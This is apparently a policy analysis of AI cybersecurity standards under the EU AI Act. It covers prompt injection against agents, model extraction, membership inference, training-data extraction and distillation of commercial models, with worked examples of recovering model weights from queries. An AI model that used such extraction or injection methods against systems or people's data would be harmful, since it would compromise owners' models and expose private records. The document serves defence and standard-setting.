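*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, either giving the agents harmful instructions directly or hiding them in material that the agents read. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, led an agent to break its rules, for example by giving unauthorised access to data. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 30 would have a more than 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

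Defences against prompt injection, like those against adversarial examples, have so far tended to fail against new attacks even when they stopped old ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model ignore its own rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

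Some developers reported better results that year. In August 2025, Anthropic said that attacks on its browser agent had succeeded in 23.6% of tests without special safeguards and in 11.2% with them. In November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with newer safeguards, even against an attacker that adapted. The tests differed, so the figures do not show exactly how much the agent improved. All these measurements concern 2025 models that companies have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against an agent on sale in December 2026.

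They also show that results are again hard to compare. For pictures, researchers could at least agree on a limit of 8 steps. For agents, the success rate depends on the number of attempts, the tools the agent can use, what the attacker knows and what counts as harm. Reading a private file and emptying a bank account both count as one success unless the tester weighs them differently. The draft European standard prEN 18282 has clauses on adversarial testing and on generative AI, so its drafters have had to deal with some of these choices.

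The 2021 report does contain a control that would help, the rule of "least privilege", which limits access to what a job requires. If an assistant that summarises emails has no permission to send any, hidden instructions cannot make it forward them. General security standards have long covered least privilege, so they are more useful against prompt injection than against adversarial examples. But a company that looked up attacks through inputs in ENISA's table would not find the rule, because ENISA left access control out of its entries on evasion. That made sense for a camera but is a mistake for an agent. The company would also have to apply the rule differently, because ENISA wrote it to restrict people's access to the model, while an agent needs limits on the model's own access to everything else.

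## Model theft and leakage of training data

Copying a model or finding out what data it was trained on does not change how the system works. Either can happen through disclosure, when the model file or the data leaks, or through an oracle attack, when someone with ordinary access works out the parameters or the data from the model's answers. General security standards help far more against disclosure than against oracle attacks.

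### Leaks that general standards address

A stolen model file is much like any other stolen file. Access control limits who can open it. Classification marks data such as patients' X-rays as sensitive and tells staff how to store and send them. A contract can oblige a supplier to protect what it receives, which matters because the company that builds a model often does not own the data. A hospital that hires a software firm, for example, may have to hand over its images.

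ENISA's table of threats understates how much the standards help against model theft and leaks. ENISA attributes some leaks to suppliers with poor security, but lists the control on suppliers' contracts only under compromised components and failures. It lists the control that covers data classification and encryption only under poisoning. A company that read only the rows on disclosure would miss both controls.

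In an oracle attack, the attacker uses the system as its owner intended. ENISA illustrates access control with the rule that a user who can submit inputs should not have access to the model's configuration. An attacker can follow that rule and still calculate the configuration from the model's outputs.

### Recovering a model from its answers

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. The textbook case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant:

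f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 secret numbers, and each answer gives the attacker one equation. Suppose a website estimates house prices from floor area and number of rooms. It returns €390,000 for 100 square metres and four rooms, €393,000 for 101 square metres and four rooms, and €400,000 for 100 square metres and five rooms. Each square metre therefore adds €3,000 and each room €10,000, which leaves a constant of €50,000. The attacker has the whole model after three queries, all of which could have come from a customer comparing houses. A linear model with 1,000 inputs would take 1,001 queries.

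Logistic regression, a common classifier, converts such a sum into a probability p. The attacker can recover the sum by calculating log(p / (1 − p)), then solve the same equations. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy models on Amazon's machine-learning service.

Deep neural networks are too complicated to solve this way, so attackers usually train a substitute on the answers. But parts of a network can be linear. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited the linear last layer of a language model, which turns a list of internal values into a score for every possible next token. They recovered this layer from two OpenAI models for less than $20. The layer was only a small part of each model. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack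 harder.

### Recovering the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. If a model's prediction has 99.9% confidence for one patient's record but about 90% for similar records, an attacker may suspect that the model was trained on that patient's record. If the model was trained at an HIV clinic, the presence of the record in the training data would be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

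Model inversion reconstructs what the training data looked like. An attacker with access to a face-recognition model can start with a grey picture and keep adjusting it to raise the model's confidence that it shows a certain employee. The result is usually a blurred likeness rather than a copy of any one training photograph, but it may be enough to recognise the person.

Language models can also repeat training text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes stopped and produced other text, some of it memorised from its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.

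### Giving less detail in the answers

ENISA lists seven controls against oracle attacks. It gives examples from general standards for five of them: access rights, identity checks, staff training, regular audits and keeping details of the model from outsiders. The other two limit what an attacker can learn from the model's answers, either by making the answers less detailed or by using differential privacy. ENISA cites only research literature for these two.

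A classifier might give less detail by reporting its decision without the probability. ENISA also suggests varying the detail according to who is asking. However, it warned that an attacker can often compensate for limited information by sending more queries.

Withholding the probability raises the number of queries needed to copy a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs from 1,001 to about 20,000. Suppose a bank uses such a model and it answers only "accept" or "refuse". The attacker takes one accepted application and one refused application, tries the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the interval in which the answer changes. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within about a millionth of the original distance. Each boundary point gives one equation, and 1,000 suitable points determine the model, apart from a scale factor that does not affect its decisions.

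A program could send that many queries in an afternoon unless the bank limited them. None of ENISA's 37 controls limits queries. ENISA recommends attack detection and incident response against evasion but not against oracle attacks, even though a long series of queries is one of the few signs an oracle attack leaves.

### Differential privacy and federated learning

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one person's record. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible models:

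Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The probabilities come from randomness that the developer adds to training. Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data, the definition limits how sure the attacker can become:

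| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Greatest possible certainty that the record was included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

ENISA asks for differential privacy "to a sufficient degree" but names no value for ε, the parameter that sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. A model trained with ε at 0 cannot learn anything from the data. Raising ε to 10 leaves almost no guarantee, although real attacks may reveal much less than that limit allows. Two developers could therefore both claim to follow ENISA's advice while offering very different protection.

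One technique on ENISA's list, PATE, divides the training data among many "teacher" models so that each person's record is used to train only one. The teachers vote on labels for new examples, and the developer adds noise to the vote counts and trains a final model on the noisy results. One person's record can change at most one teacher's vote, and the noise hides a difference that small.

Unlike terse answers, this protection does not weaken as the attacker sends more queries to the finished model. The loss of performance that ENISA warns about is likely to be worst for rare cases. If only three patients in the data have a certain disease, a model that can barely depend on any one patient will learn little about that disease. This is a problem for a medical device, because Article 15 also requires accuracy.

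Differential privacy protects the people whose records are in the training data, but it does little to prevent model theft. Even if the house-price website had trained its model with differential privacy, an attacker could still recover the weights with three queries.

Federated learning protects data during training. Several hospitals can train a shared X-ray model by sending model updates to one another or to a coordinator, without moving the images. They therefore do not need to trust a supplier with the images, although the updates can still reveal information about them. Once in use, the model answers queries like any other, so federated learning alone does not stop an oracle attack. ENISA therefore lists it only as a protection against data disclosure.

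### Why the 2023 conclusions leave out theft

Bezombes and colleagues list confidentiality first in their table of attacks and give oracle attacks and model disclosure as examples. Neither appears in their conclusions, which name only data poisoning and adversarial examples as research gaps relevant to the AI Act. Despite this omission, the 2021 report gives no reason to think that defences against extraction and membership inference were ready to standardise.

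The draft Act's wording explains much of the omission. Bezombes and colleagues were comparing standards with a legal text, and draft Article 15 named no attacks on confidentiality, which legislators added only later. When Bezombes and colleagues say which parts of Article 15 suffer from immature technology, they list in brackets the two attacks that the draft named.

But Bezombes and colleagues also omit theft from their list of active research topics, which does not depend on the Act, though the list ends with "etc." They may have thought that ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 dealt with confidentiality well enough, but they never say so, and they never call theft a minor threat. The draft's wording is therefore the better explanation for theft's absence from the conclusions, while its omission from the research list could be deliberate or an oversight.

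Theft deserved a mention even under the draft. ENISA describes oracle attacks as a possible first step towards evasion or poisoning, and an attacker with a copy of a model can prepare adversarial examples without sending the owner further suspicious queries. Omitting theft could also have affected funding, because the report's recommendation on research gives countermeasures against adversarial attacks as its example.

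### Distillation of commercial language models

By 2026, AI companies were reporting extraction on a scale that ENISA's reports had not discussed. One method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but a competitor can also distil them without permission. The competitor's model gains some of the original's capabilities but not its parameters, and it can have a completely different design.

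In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of sending more than 16 million queries to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the queries to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some queries asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, and others had it grade answers to give the competitor a training signal. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

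The later figures are larger. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figures may overlap, so they should not be added.

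All these numbers come from a company that competes with those it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its logs. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Their advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but Anthropic released that model in September 2025, so the advisory contains at least one error or imprecise date. Critics mostly dispute the accusers' motive and the label they use. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

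ENISA's controls are poorly suited to these campaigns. Hiding probabilities gives little protection when the valuable output is the text itself, and differential privacy and federated learning protect training data, which these competitors were not trying to obtain. The closest equivalent to giving less detail is to hide a model's reasoning and show only the final answer.

OpenAI hides its model's reasoning, and attackers have tried to extract it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, explains that the operators manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced its hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard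 evidence.

In OpenAI's internal tests, such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 日本時事新聞's report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). This is a large improvement, at least against the attacks OpenAI tried, but at 0.2%, 13 million attempts would still yield 26,000 successes if nobody intervened. A competitor can also still train on the final answers.

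Companies therefore also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Such a prompt is harmless on its own but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has built software to detect such patterns, shares information with other laboratories and has tightened identity checks on the kinds of account that attackers most often abuse.

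General standards are more useful here than the house-price example suggests. Attackers needed false accounts to send so many queries, and some used stolen access keys, so familiar security measures such as checking identities, protecting keys and analysing logs can help. These measures do less against a competitor who buys transcripts of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct querying.

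The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is less useful. A chatbot company might accept the occasional false alarm, but the maker of an X-ray system could not, because a doctor mistaken for an attacker would receive a deliberately worse answer. A safer option for that maker, which a public chatbot lacks, is to admit only known hospitals and limit each one to a plausible number of images a day.

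## Assessors, certification and overlapping EU laws

If the maker of X-ray software believes that admitting only known hospitals and limiting their queries protects its model well enough, an assessor has to check this before the product goes on sale. In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues found that no standard adequately described the knowledge and skills such an assessor needs.

### What assessors were missing

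Bezombes and colleagues identified two gaps in standards, one concerning people who validate, test, audit and certify AI systems, and the other concerning people who audit AI management systems, meaning a company's processes for developing or using AI. The international AI subcommittee, SC 42, was preparing a project on the second gap, but Bezombes and colleagues could not tell whether it would be sufficient.

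Standards already existed for related skills, but not for the combination of formal evaluation and adversarial machine learning. ISO/IEC 27006, which appears in the report's annex, sets requirements for bodies that certify information-security management, and ISO/IEC 19896 covers people who evaluate products under the Common Criteria. Someone who meets either standard may never have built an adversarial example, while machine-learning engineers who build them every day may have no experience of formal evaluation.

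Bezombes and colleagues feared that bodies without the right skills would make bad assessments and "even bias the market". They do not explain how, but it would probably happen because a manufacturer can usually choose among the approved bodies for its type of product, so a body that overlooks weaknesses could win customers from more careful ones. For example, an assessor who runs only the older attacks will pass a model protected by defensive distillation, while one who knows the later research will break it within a day.

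They also expected attackers to use AI to exploit existing vulnerabilities more efficiently and defenders to use it to monitor their systems, so assessors would have to understand both uses.

The seventh recommendation is for standards on both the competence of assessors and the tools they use. Existing standards on trustworthiness lacked methods for assessing conformity. Bezombes and colleagues worried that committees would write a separate method for each characteristic, even where characteristics overlap or conflict.

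### Who checks a high-risk system

How much this gap matters depends on who checks the AI system. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, this varies by system. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to assess products under an EU law.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device | Usually a notified body, under the procedure in the product's own law |
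| Biometric system in Annex III, such as one that picks faces out of a crowd | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| System in the other seven areas of Annex III, such as recruitment or critical infrastructure | The provider |

Most Annex III systems have no outside assessor. The company that sells a recruitment system, for example, assesses it itself, and a market surveillance authority may examine it later. A competence standard for notified bodies would not change this unless the Commission used its power to extend outside assessment to these areas. But the recommendation covers everyone who performs conformity assessments, including providers. The gap may be more dangerous when a provider assesses its own system, because nobody else checks for mistakes before the system is in use.

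The finding applies fully to medical devices, because their assessors cannot always rely on reading the documentation. Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. Article 43 extends this rule to products under Annex I, which include medical devices.

If there is no harmonised standard for cybersecurity, the provider of a biometric system must have an outside body assess it. That body then has no harmonised standard for judging the system's security and no detailed standard for the skills of its own staff.

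Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to have staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and knowledge of the Act's requirements, which include cybersecurity. It does not specify how much experience the staff need or which tests they must be able to run. National authorities have to decide that when they designate a body, and without a shared measure of competence they may reach different answers.

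### What the new competence standards require

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard that SC 42 had been preparing (ISO, 2025). It applies to bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

The competence clauses appear in NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board uses to examine such bodies. Each auditor needs:

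- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work connected with AI;
- at least 24 hours of training on auditing AI management systems;
- recent auditing experience, amounting to at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems in the last five years.

Security is a small part of these requirements. The audit team as a whole must know about risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias, and "if applicable information and data security". It must also know about machine learning and software development, and be able to trace signs of serious incidents to the responsible part of the management system. No clause on technical competence requires anyone to be able to craft an adversarial example, look for a backdoor or try to extract a model. Someone with four years in data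 protection and another year on AI projects could meet the experience requirement without ever having tested a system's security.

This is reasonable for an audit of management, which checks that the company tests its models and acts on the results, but not whether the tests would detect a well-made backdoor. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore fills much of the second gap that Bezombes and colleagues described, but very little of the first.

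According to the final draft of the standard, which ISO circulated earlier in 2025, a product certification scheme can reuse a management system certificate to avoid examining the same thing twice. This saves work on the company's processes, but the scheme still needs someone to test the product.

The draft also bars certification bodies from advising their own clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. This protects their independence but may make specialists harder to find, since a firm that knows how to attack models can earn money helping a company improve its defences, but then cannot certify that company.

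European committees have been working more directly on the assessment of AI systems. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) reviews current methods and tools. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Their planned standard, *AI Conformity assessment framework*, is to provide procedures for each phase of an AI system's life, mainly for those who run certification schemes and evaluate, test or certify AI. The committees approved the project in October 2024, and ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards body, lists it as prEN 18285. The standard's stated scope covers procedures and processes, not the skills of the people who carry them out.

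JTC 21 has published a standard on professional competence, EN 18274, but it is for AI ethicists. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists it among the committee's major publications and lists no equivalent for people who test the security of AI systems. Judging by these documents, the first gap remains open.

### Certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

The eighth recommendation is that legislators keep the AI Act consistent with other EU cybersecurity laws. One product can fall under several of these laws, so a company might have to prove much the same thing to different authorities. Bezombes and colleagues also wanted to prevent national authorities from duplicating one another's work.

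The two most relevant laws are the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cybersecurity Act lets the EU create certification schemes for technology products, services and processes. The Cyber Resilience Act, still a proposal when ENISA published its report, sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU. It applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems take effect.

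Legislators have linked both laws to Article 15:

| Route | Provision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity certificate | AI Act, Article 42(2) | The system has a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU scheme whose reference appears in the *Official Journal* |
| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 12 | The product and the manufacturer's processes meet that law's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires |
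| Certificate used for the Cyber Resilience Act | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 27(8), then Article 12 | The certificate covers that law's requirements, and the manufacturer also meets the conditions of Article 12 |

None of these routes covers accuracy or robustness, the other subjects of Article 15.

A further limit is that a certificate counts only "in so far as" it covers the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. If a certificate covers only how a company's face-recognition software stores passwords, encrypts data and installs updates, authorities would have to accept it on those points. The company would still need other evidence that the software resists poisoning and evasion.

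Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act also differ in their level of assurance, which can be basic, substantial or high. At the basic level, an evaluation must include at least a review of the technical documentation, and a scheme may let the manufacturer issue its own statement of conformity. At the high level, evaluators must also test whether the product can resist skilled attackers. Bezombes and colleagues pointed out that nobody had defined how these levels would apply under the AI Act. Article 42(2) accepts a manufacturer's own statement as well as a certificate, and it still does not specify which level a high-risk system needs, so the scheme would have to specify it.

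When ENISA's report came out, no one had officially requested a certification scheme for AI. A year later, *Standardization* (Mitrakas, 2024), a presentation on behalf of ENISA's certification unit, listed a feasibility study for such a scheme. The study was to examine how far the EU could reuse EUCC, its scheme based on the Common Criteria, and where AI would need additional security objectives or different evaluation methods. No official request appears to have followed by December 2026, so providers have no certificate designed to cover the attacks listed in Article 15(5).

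The Cyber Resilience Act may offer the more practical route, because many manufacturers have to comply with it anyway. Its essential requirements include access control, protection of data and a small attack surface, which are familiar from general security standards but do not test resistance to adversarial examples. However, Article 12 also requires the manufacturer to demonstrate the protection that Article 15 of the AI Act calls for, and according to a recital, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. One declaration can serve both laws, which saves paperwork, but the manufacturer still has to show that its model is secure, and the lack of an AI security standard is as much of a problem under either law.

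Makers of medical devices and most motor vehicles cannot use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes those products, which have their own rules. The maker of the X-ray software is therefore excluded, even though the software faces the same attacks.

Under Article 12, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies, and a body designated under that Act can check the requirements of both laws once a national authority has confirmed that it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions for assessors. However, for certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act treats as important or critical, that Act's procedure governs the cybersecurity part if the Act requires a stricter check than the provider's own. This partly addresses the eighth recommendation, although the joint assessors will need even broader skills than those ENISA found lacking.

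In 2024, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre published a similar gap analysis for the proposed Cyber Resilience Act. For each essential requirement, it lists the relevant existing standards and what they leave out. This format is more useful than the annexes of the 2023 report because a committee can see which requirements lack a standard. The European Commission also prepared a request for standards that would turn the Act's essential requirements into detailed technical specifications.

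### The proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2019 Cybersecurity Act. The Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) describes the implementation of the certification framework as "stalled". The proposal aims to produce schemes faster, make certificates more useful for complying with other laws, and reduce the burden on assessors who work under several of those laws. It would also give ENISA a broader role, with more money and staff.

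The proposal would also let ENISA write some of the technical detail itself. According to *Standardisation for the Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a position paper from Germany's standards body, DIN, Article 18 would have ENISA draft technical specifications to support EU cybersecurity law, take part in developing standards and, "where relevant", lead the work. Article 77(3) and a recital provide for ENISA specifications where technical detail is needed and no relevant standard exists yet, so ENISA could fill some of the gaps it reported in 2023.

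The standards bodies object to this. CEN and CENELEC (2026) want European standards to remain the main basis for certification schemes, with ENISA's specifications used only as a last resort. DIN fears a parallel system for setting standards, which would need the same scarce experts and leave them less time for international committees. It also fears that European specifications could diverge from international standards and create trade barriers. DIN argues that the established process is open to all interested parties and works by consensus.

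The best argument for the Commission's approach is the delay in producing standards. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements partly because standards were late. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, notes that delays in harmonised standards create uncertainty and raise compliance costs for companies. An agency can work to a deadline without having to wait for the members of a standards committee to agree.

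ENISA's record weakens this argument. The EU took more than four years to adopt EUCC after the Commission requested it in 2019, although the Common Criteria already existed. German industry's position paper, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, calls the development of EU certification schemes "slow, bureaucratic and costly". Governments and the Commission share responsibility for these problems, but the record gives little reason to expect ENISA to be quick.

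Using ENISA only as a fallback seems better, provided that the law specifies how long ENISA must wait for a standard. Even then, an ENISA specification would create a presumption of conformity with Article 15 only if it became part of a certification scheme that covers the article, or if the Commission adopted its content as a common specification under the AI Act.

The proposal contains detailed rules for conformity assessment bodies. DIN wants the EU to rely instead on the ISO/IEC 17000 series, especially ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, and to add security-specific rules only where strictly necessary. This would avoid duplication, which also concerned ENISA. But the general standards require competent staff without listing the skills needed to test a neural network, so AI is probably one of the cases where extra rules are necessary.

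The European Parliament and the Council must approve the proposal. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises them, has welcomed the revision. In *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026), published in late July, the employers' federation BusinessEurope was still asking for changes, mainly to the parts on suppliers that the EU considers risky. There is no sign that the EU had adopted the law by December 2026, so the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 continues to apply.

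### Model evaluation in the plans of July 2026

Two further documents from July 2026 deal with evaluating AI, but mostly for a different purpose. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds to the most advanced models, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Because most leading independent evaluators are outside the EU, the Commission plans to support, from 2027, an EU centre of expertise to evaluate such models. The Commission will also propose criteria for outside evaluators under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and clarify the qualifications they need.

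The evaluators would mainly examine whether a model creates large-scale risks, for example by helping criminals attack a power grid, and whether its developer has reduced those risks. This would not answer the seventh recommendation, because an assessor under Article 15 has to find out whether an attacker can manipulate the system itself. A model that is no help to hackers could still misread a manipulated X-ray. The Commission also states that the new centre will not be a conformity assessment body.

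Some of the skills overlap, since people who test whether safeguards can be bypassed learn a lot about attacking models. ENISA is also to add AI skills to its European framework of cybersecurity professions and define new roles where needed, which could eventually help notified bodies write job descriptions. The Commission plans training alongside this, but for security staff who use AI tools.

The action plan mentions data and model poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection in a single sentence, which tells companies to assess and mitigate them in line with the AI Act. It also promises research on defence against adversarial attacks, which partly answers ENISA's call for funding. The Commission wants to review one group of international standards, but these cover how researchers report software flaws to manufacturers.

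*ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, published the same month (ENISA, 2026), is mainly about attackers who use AI and defenders who cannot repair their software fast enough. One company told ENISA it had registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. When it began using the most advanced AI tools, it found about 500 a day.

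ENISA suggests EU-wide benchmarks that would evaluate advanced models using simulated networks and chains of attacks. These would measure how well a model can carry out attacks, so they would not provide the robustness measures the agency asked for in 2021 and 2023. ENISA also recommends that national authorities develop the capacity to evaluate products with AI functions and validate their security, which comes closer to addressing the competence gap. It does not say what skills this requires or which standard the evaluators should use, nor does it return to the gaps it identified in 2023.

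## The draft European standard for AI cybersecurity and the guidance that preceded it

In March 2023, Bezombes and colleagues asked for guidance on applying general security standards to AI. ENISA published a framework three months later. ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 27090 on threats to AI systems, and ETSI has written baseline requirements. None of these gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 for that purpose, but it became public only in May 2026 and is still a draft.

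### ENISA's framework and its three layers

Polemi and Praça (2023), in *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI*, expected the AI Act to enter into force before the standards were ready. They wrote the framework to help companies and national authorities in the meantime, and arranged existing good practice in three layers:

- General security protects the computers, networks and staff accounts on which an AI system depends. This layer covers risk assessment, ISO/IEC 27002, the Common Criteria and EU security law.
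- AI-specific security deals with threats to data and models, and with controls, tests and tools to counter them.
- Sector-specific security adds advice for energy, health, cars and telecommunications.

The maker of X-ray software would therefore secure its servers first, then consider poisoning and evasion, and finally the rules for medical devices. This order follows from the framework's main recommendation to add AI-specific practices to a company's existing security. Polemi and Praça also cite a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning in industry. Most of the attacks respondents reported were on ordinary infrastructure, while evasion accounted for 2.1% and poisoning for 1.4%. This supports starting with general security, although companies may fail to notice attacks on their models.

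The framework does little to explain how general standards apply to AI. Polemi and Praça recommend ISO/IEC 27002 for technical controls, but do not explain what each control means for a training set or a model. Much of the second layer repeats ENISA's 2021 report, and its list of threats leaves out oracle attacks.

The third layer depends on what advice already existed. For cars, it draws on a joint study by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre with five attack scenarios, including altered street signs and poisoned training data for recognising stop signs. For health, it lists a standard of definitions, a white paper on AI in health, ENISA reports on smart hospitals and on disguising patients' identities, and EU guidance on securing medical devices. Judging by their titles, none of the health documents is about attacks on models.

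Polemi and Praça write that "No new standards or legislative instruments are needed", only guidelines, good practices and tools for evaluating AI security. This is hard to reconcile with ENISA's finding, in a report three months earlier, that standards did not fully reflect machine learning or adequately describe the competence of assessors. The sentence appears in the chapter on general security, which has many standards, so they may have meant it only for general security.

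They also sent 30 questions to national authorities and received ten replies. None reported having auditors or certification bodies for AI security, or AI-specific metrics that companies had to use. Three countries had test environments, but for information technology in general, and two offered guidance and self-assessment tools for AI security. Polemi and Praça concluded that the authorities were poorly prepared. Ten replies are too few to describe the whole EU, though authorities that had made progress probably had more reason to answer.

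### ISO/IEC 27090 and ETSI's baseline requirements

ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to what Bezombes and colleagues had in mind. It comes from the international security committee and gives guidance on addressing threats to AI systems, so it could connect the vocabulary of security specialists with that of AI developers. In May 2026, prEN 18282 still cited it as a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies vote and comment. It is unclear whether ISO and IEC have published the final version since.

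Even as a draft, ISO/IEC 27090 has influenced the European work. prEN 18282 takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from it, with small changes. But ISO/IEC 27090 contains only guidance.

ETSI has gone further and written requirements. In 2025 it set out thirteen principles in a technical specification, TS 104 223, which it then turned into a European standard, EN 304 223. The principles apply from design to disposal and cover infrastructure and the supply chain as well as data, models and prompts, so a company can find conventional and AI-specific measures in one place. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) excludes systems that academics build and test only for research.

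National standards bodies approved the European version, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. Lithuania's public enquiry on ETSI's draft ran from 25 September to 24 November 2025, and the Slovenian edition of the finished standard came out less than two months later, in early January 2026. The draft has 16 pages, compared with more than 50 for prEN 18282.

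Scott Cadzow, who co-wrote ENISA's 2023 gap analysis and chairs the ETSI committee, said the standard meant that organisations could have "full confidence" in resilient AI systems, according to Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. That claim is too strong for a baseline standard, especially since ENISA warned in 2021 that no control on its list offers complete protection. ETSI plans to add more prescriptive specifications where necessary, on matters such as confidentiality and copyright.

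ETSI's EN 304 223 is useful to a company that wants requirements it can follow now. But the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards that support the AI Act, so a provider that follows EN 304 223 still has to show by other means that its system meets Article 15.

### The order of work in prEN 18282

prEN 18282 is titled *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, and its stated objective is to support Article 15(5). The contents list, introduction, scope and some of the definitions are free to read. The rest is for sale, and the German edition from DIN costs at least €149.80. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what a provider must do about them.

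In November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop harmonised standards for AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The main clauses of the draft follow the order of a security analysis:

| Clause | Subject | First page |
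|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cybersecurity framework for the AI system | 17 |
| 6 | Relevant circumstances | 18 |
| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities | 20 |
| 8 | Threats | 21 |
| 9 | Relevant risks | 23 |
| 10 | Choosing and implementing measures | 24 |
| 11 | Verification and testing | 36 |
| 12 | Documentation | 39 |

Article 15(5) uses the phrase "relevant circumstances". The drafters define circumstances as short-term conditions that create or shape a risk, and use "environment" for long-term factors. Under these definitions, a hospital's permanent network is part of the X-ray software's environment, while a week in which the hospital accepts images from a borrowed scanner would be a circumstance.

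The draft deals with vulnerabilities before threats, whereas ENISA's 2021 report began with threats. Starting with vulnerabilities could help a provider find one that has no known remedy, unless the drafters describe vulnerabilities as missing controls, as ENISA sometimes did. Clauses 7 and 8 each have a sub-clause on linking vulnerabilities, threats and measures.

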